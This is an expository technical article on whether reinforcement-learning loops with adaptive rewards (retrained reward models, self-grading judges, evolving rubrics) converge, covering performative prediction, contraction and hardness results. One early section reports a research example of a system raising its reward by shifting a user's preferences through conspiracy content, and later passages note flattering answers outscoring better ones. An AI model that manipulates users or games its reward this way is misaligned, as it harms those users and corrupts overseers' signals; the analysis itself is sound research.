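# Rewards that change in response to the learner: what convergence theory guarantees

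## What does it mean for a reward to respond to the learner?

An adaptive reward is a reward function that changes because of what the learner does. In reinforcement learning, a program called the learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each one, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions. Textbooks treat the reward function as fixed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and nothing the thermostat learns changes that rule. In much of the training of current language models, the reward changes as the policy does, because developers retrain the scoring model on the policy's own answers, have the policy grade itself, or rewrite the grading instructions in response to its latest output.

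Three branches of mathematics bear on whether such a loop settles. Performative prediction studies models whose deployment changes the data they are meant to predict. Two-timescale stochastic approximation studies pairs of coupled learners, one of which changes much more slowly than the other. No-regret learning studies a learner's total reward when rewards may change from round to round, whether or not the loop settles. None of these fields was developed for language models, so applying their results takes a fair amount of translation.

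### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

For a language model, the policy π gives a probability π(y|x) to each response y to a prompt x. In the standard set-up one prompt and one complete response make up a whole episode, so there is no long chain of moves as in chess, only a single action that happens to be a text. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and the reward has to come from somewhere else. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they like better. These marks are preference labels. Developers then fit a reward model r_φ, a network with parameters φ that gives each response a score, usually on the Bradley–Terry assumption that

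P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))).

A gap of one point means people pick the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. The formula depends only on gaps, so adding any constant to all the scores for a given prompt doesn't change how well they fit.

A language-model judge is a language model that reads the response and returns a score or a preference. Some judges are only prompted to do this, while others are also fine-tuned. The prompt often contains a rubric, which is a list of criteria c₁ to c_K. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum, Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y), where s is the judge's score on one criterion.

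A policy that simply maximises r_φ tends to end up with responses unlike any that people labelled, and there the scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the neighbourhood of a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses, times a weight λ:

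maximise over π:  E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the basis of a training method:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r = λ log(π_r/π_ref) + λ log Z. Put that into the objective, and it becomes λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π_r). The policy has no influence on the first term. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_r, the solution written above, so no other policy does as well.

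When λ is small, a slight change in the reward can completely change the optimal policy. If there are only two possible responses, equally likely under π_ref and with rewards one point apart, the optimal policy at λ = 1 gives the better one a probability of 73%. At λ = 0.1, the odds in its favour are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) uses λ = 0.0001 in its experiments. At that weight, a gap of only 0.001 points would produce the same odds if training reached the optimum, but the experiments stop before then, after 6,000 steps.

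All of this assumes that the reward r is fixed. If the reward depends on the policy, written r_π, then the policy appears on both sides: π ∝ π_ref · exp(r_π/λ). The formula no longer gives the policy directly, and we have to solve it for π. It may have one solution or several, or none if r_π changes discontinuously with π. A training loop that repeatedly recomputes the right-hand side from the current policy may or may not reach a solution.

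### Drift and response

Rewards also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the learner, such as when a company rewrites its style guide or a new team of labellers takes over. Machine-learning researchers call the general problem concept drift. Drift allows arbitrary sources of change, whereas in the framework of *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the deployed model determines the data. The framework also requires that deploying the same model at two different times produce the same data. By that test, if the same policy faces one reward in March and a different one in June, either something other than the learner has changed the reward or the reward was still adjusting to an earlier policy, a complication the basic theory leaves out.

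People's responses to a prediction can help make it true or make it false. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example of each. A platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, and the visitor watches it partly because of its placement. A traffic service reports that a road is clear, so drivers switch to it and the road fills up. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of the second kind, in which everyone leaving a concert takes the route that the navigation system rates fastest, so it stops being the fastest.

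The distinction between response and drift matters because a learner can gain by changing its reward function only if the reward responds to its actions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a decision process in which each action helps determine both the next state and the next reward function. In one example, a system can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy content. Bob at first rates exposure at −100, but once exposed, he rates further exposure at +100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the policy that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time of each step exposes him at every step. If Bob's tastes had changed on their own, the system could not have sped up the change.

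### How a language-model reward comes to respond

Retraining is probably the most common way to make a reward respond to the learner. Iterated RLHF, which Wolf and colleagues study, repeats a cycle of sampling pairs of responses from the latest policy, labelling them, training a reward model on the labels, and optimising the policy against it. Retraining makes sense because a changed policy writes kinds of responses that were not in the old reward model's training data. Other schemes link the two updates more closely. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating the policy and refitting the reward model to the updated policy's responses. *Cooper* (2025) updates both inside one loop. A rule picks out one of the policy's correct answers, a second language model writes a wrong counterpart, and the pair is used to train the reward model.

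The judge may also share its weights with the policy. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B over three rounds to write responses and, under a grading prompt, score them, so every update to the policy also changed the judge. They reported that both abilities improved, and saw this as an advantage over a separate frozen reward model, which cannot improve during training. *SPARK* (2025) also trains one model in both roles, and describes the result as a positive feedback loop that fosters stability. In control theory, positive feedback is usually destabilising, but *SPARK* anchors its loop with tasks where a program can check the answers. The loop in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) has no such anchor. Its reward for a response is the response's log-probability under the current policy, so when that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the reward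 rises from −0.69 to −0.51 with no new evidence about the response's quality.

Lastly, the judge's weights may stay frozen while its instructions change. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) draws new criteria from comparisons of responses during training, because a static rubric can become obsolete, and reports gains of up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone. *DR Tulu* (2025) derives new criteria by contrasting the policy's own attempts at a task. When the policy began to put irrelevant code into its answers, the rubric acquired criteria that penalised code, and the code became rarer. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains the model that writes the rubric alongside the policy. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that have stopped separating good responses from bad. Its revisions keep the number of criteria and their maximum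 scores fixed, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.7 late in training may not mean the same as 0.7 early on. The gains in these papers are evidence about the finished policies, not about whether the criteria would ever stop changing. Shan and Shao list feedback loops and criterion drift among the risks of updating rubric and policy together.

A judge with frozen weights and a fixed prompt is not adaptive in this sense, however badly the policy exploits it, because exploitation raises the average score without changing the scoring function.

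### A loop in two equations

Suppose that a judge's score for an answer peaks at a length of φ words and falls off on either side, and that the policy always writes answers of θ words. Each round, developers refit the judge to labels on the policy's latest answers and then optimise the policy against the judge:

φ_{t+1} = a + b·θ_t

θ_{t+1} = φ_{t+1}

The stable signal, a, is the part of the target that comes from outside the loop. The feedback strength, b, is how many words the judge's preferred length moves when the policy's answers grow by one word. Labellers who read long answers all day might come to see them as normal, which makes b positive, or tire of them, which makes b negative. If a = 100, b = 0.5 and the initial answers are 300 words long, the judge's preferred length after refitting is 100 + 0.5 × 300 = 250 words, and the policy moves to that length.

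This model is heavily simplified, since the second equation has no KL penalty and the policy moves all the way to the current reward's optimum in every round. But its form is close to an example from Perdomo and colleagues, in which one part of a coin's bias is unaffected by predictions and another is proportional to the model's parameter. The model also separates drift from response, because a new style guide changes a, while the policy affects the reward only through b·θ.

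### Two readings of the loop

Performative prediction has one learner and a world that responds to it. Because a training loop has two learners, we must decide which one to treat as the world before applying any theorem.

On what may be called the *predictor reading*, the learner is the reward model, which predicts which responses people will prefer. Deploying it means optimising a policy against it, and that policy's labelled responses are the data it induces. The distribution map D takes the reward model's parameters φ to the distribution of those data, so the policy optimisation is part of D. Retraining sets φ_{t+1} to the parameters with the lowest average loss on data from D(φ_t). This requires D to be a function, so the same φ must always lead to the same distribution. That holds if developers restart the policy from the same checkpoint in each round and optimise it fully. It fails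 if they continue from last round's policy, because the data then depend on the whole history of reward models. Pooling the preference data from all rounds also makes the training data depend on that history. In the simulations of Wolf and colleagues, where a large reward model stood in for human labellers, pooling gave by far the best results.

The *environment reading* reverses this by treating the policy as what is deployed and the reward as an environment that responds. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) use this reading in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, where a learner that adopts π faces reward function r_π and transition probabilities P_π. With one response per episode, the transitions drop out, leaving only r_π. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, also put the policy first, as the leader in a game.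 Its objective J(θ, φ) is the KL-regularised one above, and the reward model, as follower, minimises a loss L(θ, φ) on responses that the policy generates. This picture fits best when the reward model trains nearly to convergence between policy updates, a case of timescale separation. The environment reading also suits a model that grades itself better, because such a model has no separate φ to deploy but its reward is still a function of θ.

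For the answer-length loop, the two readings give the same recursion, so the choice between them doesn't matter. In larger models it does, because a small λ causes problems in different places. Under the predictor reading, it makes the induced data very sensitive to φ, since tiny changes in reward can greatly change the optimal policy. Under the environment reading, it flattens the policy's objective, so the maximum is less sharply defined and moves further when the reward changes. The optimum also differs. Under the predictor reading, it is the reward model that predicts best on the data it induces, while under the environment reading, it is the policy that scores highest under the reward it induces.

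### What "converges" can mean

In the strongest sense of convergence, the parameters reach a fixed point. The answers settle at some length, and another round of refitting returns the same judge and the same policy. Perdomo and colleagues call a model with this property performatively stable. However, a reward model can keep changing without changing the optimal policy, for example by adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a given prompt.

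In a weaker sense, the parameters stay within bounds but never stop changing. Answers might alternate indefinitely between 150 and 250 words from one round to the next, so what a developer ships depends on the round in which training ends. Wolf and colleagues raise this possibility for iterated RLHF, asking whether it cures over-optimisation, postpones it or repeats it in a cycle. Over four rounds, they saw the gains shrink and a little over-optimisation persist, but that is too few rounds to tell whether the loop was settling or cycling slowly.

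The average of the parameters over time can settle even when the parameters do not. In the cycle just described, the average answer length tends to 200 words, although no policy in the sequence wrote a 200-word answer. A theorem about averages may refer to a policy with averaged parameters or to a mixture that picks one of the past policies at random. The two can behave differently when deployed, because the mixture still writes only 150-word or 250-word answers.

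Finally, a guarantee may concern regret, which in its simplest form is how much more reward the best single fixed choice would have earned over all the rounds than the learner did. The guarantee is that any such shortfall, divided by the number of rounds, shrinks to zero. The learner's choices need not settle for this to hold. Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 in odd rounds, option B gives 1 in even rounds, and each gives 0 otherwise. A learner that always picks the rewarded option has no regret, because it earns 1 every round while the best fixed choice averages 1/2, yet it keeps switching forever. The comparison also uses the rewards that each option offered in the actual run, although with an adaptive reward a different choice would have led to different rewards.

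## When does repeated retraining settle on a fixed point?

A retraining loop settles if the data respond weakly enough to the model, and a theorem from performative prediction quantifies how weak is enough. The theorem best fits the predictor reading, in which the distribution map D maps a reward model φ to the labelled responses that deploying it produces. Perdomo and colleagues proved it for predictive models in general, with credit scoring as their test case, so it requires no assumptions about language. Its other assumptions are fairly strong, and most of the interesting questions are about cases where they fail.

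### Stable models and optimal models

Write ℓ(z; φ) for the loss of model φ on a data point z, such as a labelled pair of responses. The distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models φ and φ′,

W₁(D(φ), D(φ′)) ≤ ε · ‖φ − φ′‖.

Here W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, or earth mover's distance. It is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the answer-length loop, a judge that prefers φ words leads to labels that favour a + bφ words. If two judges' preferred lengths differ by one word, the lengths their labels favour differ by |b| words, so ε = |b|.

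A model φ_S is performatively stable if no other model fits the data from φ_S's deployment better:

E_{z∼D(φ_S)} ℓ(z; φ_S) ≤ E_{z∼D(φ_S)} ℓ(z; φ) for every φ.

A model φ_O is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss after its own deployment:

E_{z∼D(φ_O)} ℓ(z; φ_O) ≤ E_{z∼D(φ)} ℓ(z; φ) for every φ.

The two definitions differ only in the distribution on the right-hand side, but stability is much easier to check and achieve in practice than optimality, so retraining theorems are about stability. To check that a model is stable, developers can deploy it, collect data, refit, and see whether the refitted model does any better on that data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because nothing in the data it produces challenges it. To check that a model is optimal, developers would need to know what data every other model would have produced.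 Finding the optimum is also harder because the loss of a model on its own induced data, known as the performative risk, may have several local minima. Perdomo and colleagues show that it can even be concave in cases where retraining converges.

A stable model often exists even when retraining cannot reach it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the argument for existence to work on economic and election forecasts in the 1950s by Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon. Suppose a forecast and the outcome it influences both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. The graph of outcome against forecast is then an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove an analogous result for models. At least one stable model exists if the loss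 is convex and continuous, the map has finite sensitivity, and the allowed parameters form a closed and bounded set.

### The answer-length loop, solved

In the answer-length loop, the policy moves all the way to the judge's preferred length, so the two equations reduce to φ_{t+1} = a + bφ_t. If we measure length in hundreds of words, a stable signal of 100 words gives a = 1. Suppose the judge initially prefers empty answers, so φ₀ = 0.

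| Feedback strength b | Preferred length in rounds 0 to 5 | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88, 1.94 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63, 0.69 | 0.67 |
| −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | none |
| 1.2 | 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37, 7.44 | −5 |

The fixed point solves φ = 1 + bφ, which gives 1/(1 − b) unless b = 1. Subtracting that equation from the recursion leaves

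φ_t − 1/(1 − b) = bᵗ · (φ₀ − 1/(1 − b)),

so each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by b. At b = 0.5 the distance halves every round and the answers tend to 200 words. At b = −1 the distance keeps its size and changes sign, so the answers alternate between nothing and 100 words forever, although a judge that happened to start at 50 words would stay there. At b = 1.2 the distance grows by a fifth each round. The loop still has a fixed point, at −5, but every start other than −5 itself moves away from it, and a length of −500 words means nothing anyway.

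### The contraction theorem

Besides ε, the theorem depends on two properties of the loss, strong convexity and smoothness. The loss is strongly convex with constant m if, as a function of φ, it curves upward at least as sharply as the parabola (m/2)‖φ‖². It is smooth with constant L if its gradient with respect to φ changes by at most L when the data point or the parameters move by one unit. For the squared loss ½(z − φ)² of the answer-length loop, m and L are both 1.

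Let G(φ) be the model that retraining produces from the data D(φ). Perdomo and colleagues prove that

‖G(φ) − G(φ′)‖ ≤ (εL/m) · ‖φ − φ′‖.

If εL/m is below 1, exactly one stable model exists, and retraining approaches it from any start:

‖φ_t − φ_S‖ ≤ (εL/m)ᵗ · ‖φ₀ − φ_S‖.

Optimisation theorists call this a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. If each round multiplies the error by exactly εL/m, cutting it a thousandfold takes 10 rounds when εL/m is 0.5, 66 when it is 0.9 and 688 when it is 0.99. Four rounds, the number Wolf and colleagues ran in their simulations of iterated RLHF, would remove only about a third of the initial error at 0.9.

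The proof is short, especially in the version that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give. Take two deployed models, φ and φ′, and let u = G(φ) and u′ = G(φ′) be the models that retraining produces from them. Let g be the gradient of the average loss on D(φ), and g′ the gradient of the average loss on D(φ′), both evaluated at u′. Since u minimises the average loss on D(φ), strong convexity makes that loss rise steadily on the way from u to u′, and so

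g · (u′ − u) ≥ m‖u′ − u‖².

Since u′ minimises the average loss on D(φ′), the gradient g′ is zero, and we can subtract it from g without changing anything. (If u′ lies on the boundary of the allowed parameters, g′ may not be zero, but subtracting it can then only increase the left-hand side.) Now g and g′ are averages of the same function of z over two different distributions. That function changes by at most L per unit of z, and the distributions are at most ε‖φ − φ′‖ apart, so the averages differ by at most εL‖φ − φ′‖. Therefore

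m‖u′ − u‖² ≤ (g − g′) · (u′ − u) ≤ εL‖φ − φ′‖ · ‖u′ − u‖,

and dividing by m‖u′ − u‖ gives the claim. A map that always brings two points closer by a fixed factor below 1 is a contraction. Banach's fixed-point theorem says that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that repeated application leads to it.

In the proof, sensitivity limits how far the data move when the model changes. Smoothness limits how much that shift can change the gradient of the loss, and strong convexity limits how far the change in gradient can move the minimum.

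The need for strong convexity may be surprising, because ordinary supervised learning works well enough with losses that are merely convex. Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample with the linear loss ℓ = Lyφ, where φ lies between −1 and 1 and deployment produces y = εφ. The stable point is 0. But if the deployed φ is slightly positive, y is slightly positive too, and the best response is φ = −1. The best response to that is φ = +1, and retraining then alternates between −1 and +1. This happens however small ε is, because the loss is linear in φ and the sign of y alone determines which endpoint minimizes it. Smoothness is also necessary. Their second counterexample uses a loss with a kink, and at ε = 0.1 retraining can alternate between 2 and −5.

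The threshold of 1 cannot be raised in general either, because in the answer-length loop εL/m is exactly |b|, and retraining fails when b is 1 or above. Measuring the parameters in different units does not help. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) points out that doubling the scale of the parameters halves ε, but also halves L, the smoothness in the data, and divides m by four, so εL/m is unchanged.

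A loop that breaks the condition may still converge, because the theorem covers the worst possible response with a given sensitivity. In a credit-scoring simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, applicants changed features such as their number of open credit lines to get a better result from a classifier. Updating the classifier by one gradient step per deployment converged when the sensitivity, ε, was small, even though none of the values they tried met the condition in their theorem for that method.

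Real training loops resemble that simulation more than exact retraining, because developers work from samples and stop optimising before they reach the minimum. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that neither shortcut changes the threshold. Taking one gradient step per deployment converges whenever εL/m is below 1, given a suitable step size and a stable point away from the boundary. Training also converges when each step is computed from a single sampled data point, and the average squared error after k deployments falls in proportion to 1/k. They also give examples at or above the threshold in which no sequence of step sizes makes training converge.

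Smaller steps can still help, depending on the sign of the feedback. Suppose the judge in the answer-length loop moves only halfway to its refitted length each round. At b = −1, the length goes from 0 to 0.5 and stays there, because the half-step removes the overcorrection. At b = 1.2, it goes from 0 to 0.5, 1.05 and 1.66, and keeps growing without limit. Slower updates can therefore settle the loop if labellers tire of long answers, but they only delay the divergence if seeing long answers makes labellers want longer ones strongly enough.

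### How far a stable model is from an optimal one

Convergence to a stable model is less valuable if another model does much better. A biased-coin example, again from Perdomo and colleagues, shows how the stable model can differ from the optimal one. A feature x is +1 or −1, and a model predicts heads with probability ½ + φx. The true probability is ½ + (μ + bφ)x, where μ is the part of the bias that doesn't depend on the prediction and bφ is the part the prediction causes. Under squared loss, the stable model has φ = μ/(1 − b) and the optimal one has φ = μ/(1 − 2b).

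Take μ = 0.1, b = 0.2 and x = 1. The stable model has φ = 0.125 and predicts heads with probability 62.5%, which matches how often the coin lands heads. The optimal model has φ = 0.167 and predicts 66.7%, but the coin lands heads only 63.3% of the time. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, 0.2333 against 0.2344, because its higher prediction makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. Retraining on the resulting data would correct the overestimate and so move the model away from the optimum.

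Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a model can achieve a low loss: learning, which means fitting the present data well, and steering, which means pushing the data towards something easier to fit. Retraining does only the first. In the answer-length loop, steering can't lower the loss any further, because the stable judge already predicts the labels exactly and so has zero loss, the lowest possible. The same is true of a version of the traffic example that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues work out.

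Perdomo and colleagues also bound the gap. Suppose that the loss changes by at most K when the data point moves by one unit. Then every stable model and every optimal model satisfy

‖φ_O − φ_S‖ ≤ 2Kε/m.

To see why, let d be the distance between φ_S and φ_O, and compare the two models on data from D(φ_S). φ_S minimizes the loss on that data, so by strong convexity the loss of φ_O is higher by at least (m/2)d². Switching from D(φ_O) to D(φ_S) raises the loss of φ_O by at most Kεd, and its loss on D(φ_O) is no higher than the loss of φ_S on D(φ_S). So (m/2)d² ≤ Kεd, and dividing by d gives the bound. The argument doesn't require smoothness or εL/m < 1, but if ε is large the bound is too loose to be very useful. It also measures quality only by predictive loss, and a judge can predict labels very well while the labels get worse.

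### When the response jumps

The contraction theorem cannot apply to a response that jumps, because no finite ε bounds a jump. Perdomo and colleagues give the simplest case. The model is a number φ between 0 and 1, the loss is (z − φ)², and the data point z is 1 if the deployed φ is below ½ and 0 otherwise. The best fit is always φ = z, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The answer-length loop at b = −1 also alternated, but it had a stable point at 0.5 that retraining never reached. This example has no stable point, so slower updates cannot settle on one. The optimal model is φ = ½, with a loss of 0.25, but retraining on the data it produces would give 0.

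Such jumps are common where people act on a threshold. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite public schools in Wisconsin that offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The graduation rate jumps at that cutoff. A training loop could easily contain a similar jump. If developers add a penalty for padding to the rubric when more than half of the answers look padded, and drop it when fewer than half do, a tiny change in the policy can add or remove the whole penalty. Where no stable model exists, Farina and Perdomo settle for a stable mixture, which picks at random among several models.

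### When a stable point exists but is hard to find

When the response is continuous but too strong for the contraction theorem to apply, a stable model still exists on a closed and bounded set of parameters, but it may be hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a stable model is PPAD-complete once εL/m exceeds 1. This means that no efficient procedure, retraining or otherwise, can find one in general unless all PPAD problems can be solved efficiently, which is widely believed to be false.

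PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may take very long to find. The standard illustration is a huge network of one-way paths, with the starting point of one path given. That path must end somewhere, but the only obvious way to find the end is to follow the path, which may take exponentially many steps. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every other problem in the class. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

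The proof hides a hard problem inside a mild-looking response. Let T be any continuous map from the parameter set into itself whose fixed point is hard to find. Let the loss be ½‖z − φ‖², and let deploying φ produce the data point

z = (1 − s)φ + s·T(φ),

with s small. Retraining replaces φ with z, so a stable point is one where z = φ, which happens exactly where T(φ) = φ. Whoever finds the stable point has therefore found the fixed point of T. Yet because z consists mostly of φ itself, the sensitivity of this response is barely above 1. The price is precision, since the difference between z and φ is only s times the difference between T(φ) and φ, and an approximate answer has to be correspondingly more accurate.

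The border between easy and hard therefore depends on how much error one tolerates. If the stability condition has to hold to within 0.001, hard cases exist with εL/m no higher than about 1.07. Anagnostides and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for cases where εL/m exceeds 1 by a sufficiently small amount. They also prove a lower bound that does not depend on any assumption about PPAD. If a procedure learns about the loop only by deploying a model and seeing what retraining returns, the number of deployments it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

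The problem remains hard even with a squared loss and a response as simple as z = a + Bφ, where B is a matrix. It is harder than the answer-length loop, whose fixed point took one line of algebra at any b other than 1, because Anagnostides and colleagues confine each parameter to the interval from 0 to 1. Each parameter may then be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, which gives 3ᵈ combinations for d parameters. The algebra is easy only once the right combination is known.

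These are worst-case results, so a particular training loop may be much easier, but they rule out a repair that works for every strongly responsive loop. A large enough penalty on the size of the parameters raises m until εL/m drops below 1. However, Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can remove the meaningful equilibria, so that the loop converges to something that was not a stable point of the original problem.

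### Strong feedback and a stable signal

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, takes up that repair and works out what a penalised loop converges to. He considers a narrower class of responses, in which the average target for an item x after the deployment of a predictor h is

αf*(x) + b·h(x).

The function f* is the stable signal, for example the quality of a video, and α > 0 is its strength. The second term is feedback, such as the extra viewing a video gets from being displayed prominently. In the answer-length loop, αf* was the constant a.

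Each round fits a new predictor f by least squares with a penalty of weight δ on its size, minimising the average of (f(x) − y)² + δf(x)², where y is the observed target. For each x separately, setting the derivative to zero gives the recursion

f_{t+1} = (αf* + b·f_t) / (1 + δ).

It has the same form as the answer-length recursion, with both terms divided by 1 + δ. Unless it starts at its fixed point, it converges exactly when |b| < 1 + δ, and the limit is

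f_δ = α/(1 + δ − b) · f*.

Retraining therefore converges however strong the feedback is, provided the penalty is large enough. The contraction theorem could also have shown this, since the penalty multiplies m by 1 + δ and doesn't change the smoothness in the data. Hardt adds a formula for the limit, which is a positive multiple of the stable signal. The penalty moves the fixed point, as Anagnostides and colleagues warned, but in this class of responses it changes only the fixed point's scale.

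The runaway case shows how much the scale changes. At a = 1 and b = 1.2, a penalty of δ = 0.5 turns the divergent loop into 0, 0.67, 1.2, 1.63 and so on, approaching 3.33. With δ = 0.3 the limit would be 10, and with δ = 1 it would be 1.25, so the size of the limit is an artefact of the penalty. For a single quantity such as answer length, a guarantee about direction covers only the sign, which tells us little. The guarantee is more informative when the predictor scores many items, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking. Hardt argues that suitably controlled retraining still ends up ranking by quality even if a click depends 90% on a platform's display order and 10% on quality.

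The original scale can be recovered if b is known, and Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate b. In the example with δ = 0.5, the first update adds 0.667 and the second adds 0.533. Their ratio is 0.8, and multiplying by 1 + δ gives b = 1.2. The stable point of the unpenalised problem is therefore −5, as in the table. When b is above 1, that point has the opposite sign to the signal, so a system that used it to score items would rank the worst first. In that case the penalised limit seems better to deploy, even though it is not stable for the original loss. The calculation assumes exact averages and a constant b. If labels are noisy or the feedback drifts from round to round, the ratio of two updates no longer depends only on b and δ.

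Hardt's other method rescales the predictor to length 1 after each round instead of penalising it. Each new predictor is then αf* + b·h_t, where h_t is the rescaled predictor from the round before. The feedback term only reproduces the current direction, while the signal term pulls towards f* every time, and rescaling stops the feedback from piling up. If f* also has length 1 and ω_t is the angle between h_t and f*, then for any b ≥ 0

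tan(ω_t/2) ≤ (b/(α + b))ᵗ · tan(ω₀/2).

When the feedback is nine times as strong as the signal, the factor is 0.9. Suppose a predictor starts at a right angle to the signal, and so carries no information about it. It is within 39 degrees of the signal after 10 rounds and within 5 degrees after 30. The theorem excludes only one starting point, the exact opposite of f*, which a random start practically never hits.

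Without the restriction to positive feedback, the loop can fail to settle even when it starts at the right answer, f*. Suppose α = 1 and b = −2. Starting from f*, the next predictor is f* − 2f* = −f*, and the one after that is f* + 2f* = 3f*, which rescales to f*. The ranking therefore reverses in every round.

Both methods need a stable signal to learn from. If α is zero, the penalised predictor shrinks towards zero whenever it converges. The rescaled predictor stays where it began, so the loop preserves its initial ranking and adds no information to it.

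The response also has to be affine, meaning a fixed part plus a part proportional to the deployed predictor, but only on the scale on which the model makes its predictions. Hardt proves that the same recursion governs logistic models if the log-odds of the outcome are affine. This covers a Bradley–Terry reward model under one plausible kind of feedback, in which labellers see the current model's scores before they choose, and the log-odds of their preferring one response to another equal the difference in quality plus b times the difference in scores. If quality alone would give a gap of one point, and so the 73% preference worked out earlier, then with b = 0.5 the gap settles at two points and people pick the better response 88% of the time. The model still ranks the two responses correctly but overstates the difference in their quality.

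Deployment may also change how often each kind of item appears, by any amount, as long as no kind disappears. Such a change could make ε enormous, but it doesn't affect the best prediction for each item, and a model flexible enough to fit every item at once can make all of those predictions. A less flexible model has to trade errors on some items against errors on others, so how often each appears matters.

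The assumption that b is the same for every item seems the most doubtful one for preference data. Hardt also solves the case in which b varies, where the limit is αf*(x)/(1 + δ − b(x)), which is no longer a multiple of f*. Suppose a terse answer has a signal of 1 and no feedback, while a flattering one has a signal of 0.8 and b = 0.5. Without a penalty, their scores converge to 1 and 1.6, so the worse answer scores higher. A penalty of δ = 1 leaves them in the wrong order, at 0.50 and 0.53, and the better answer scores higher only when δ is above 1.5. A heavy penalty brings the ranking closer to that of the stable signal, but developers who can see only the scores cannot tell directly whether their penalty is heavy enough.

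## Do the retraining theorems carry over to reinforcement learning?

The contraction theorem concerns a predictor whose data change in response to it. On the environment reading of a training loop, developers deploy a policy, whose actions can change both the situations it later faces and the rewards it receives in them. Mandal and colleagues proved that retraining still converges in this setting if developers regularise the policy heavily enough. The amount of regularisation their theorem requires is enormous in general, but much smaller when only the reward responds to the policy, which is the usual case in language-model training.

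### Policies that change their environment

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P for the next state. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. In performative reinforcement learning, r and P both depend on the policy.

Let V(π′; π) denote the discounted total reward of policy π′ in the environment that policy π produces. The definitions for predictors carry over. A policy π is performatively stable if no π′ satisfies V(π′; π) > V(π; π), and performatively optimal if no π′ satisfies V(π′; π′) > V(π; π).

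A stable policy can differ from the optimal one even with a single state. In an example from Mandal and colleagues, a policy takes action a with probability θ and action b otherwise, and the rewards are ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b, for a small positive ε. Whenever θ is positive, b has the higher reward, so the only stable policy has θ = 0 and an expected reward of ½ per step. The expected reward for any θ is ½ + εθ(1 − 2θ), which peaks at ½ + ε/8 when θ = ¼. Taking the worse action a quarter of the time raises the reward for the better one, but retraining doesn't account for that effect because it treats the current rewards as fixed.

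### Counting visits instead of choosing actions

Total reward is a complicated function of the policy, since a different action in one state changes how often all the later states come up. Mandal and colleagues therefore work with the occupancy measure d(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the policy is in state s and takes action a there. Total reward is then Σ d(s, a)·r(s, a), which is linear in d. The constraint is that visits to each state must match arrivals:

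Σ_a d(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a} d(s′, a)·P(s | s′, a),

where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s. Dividing d(s, a) by the total visits to s recovers the policy.

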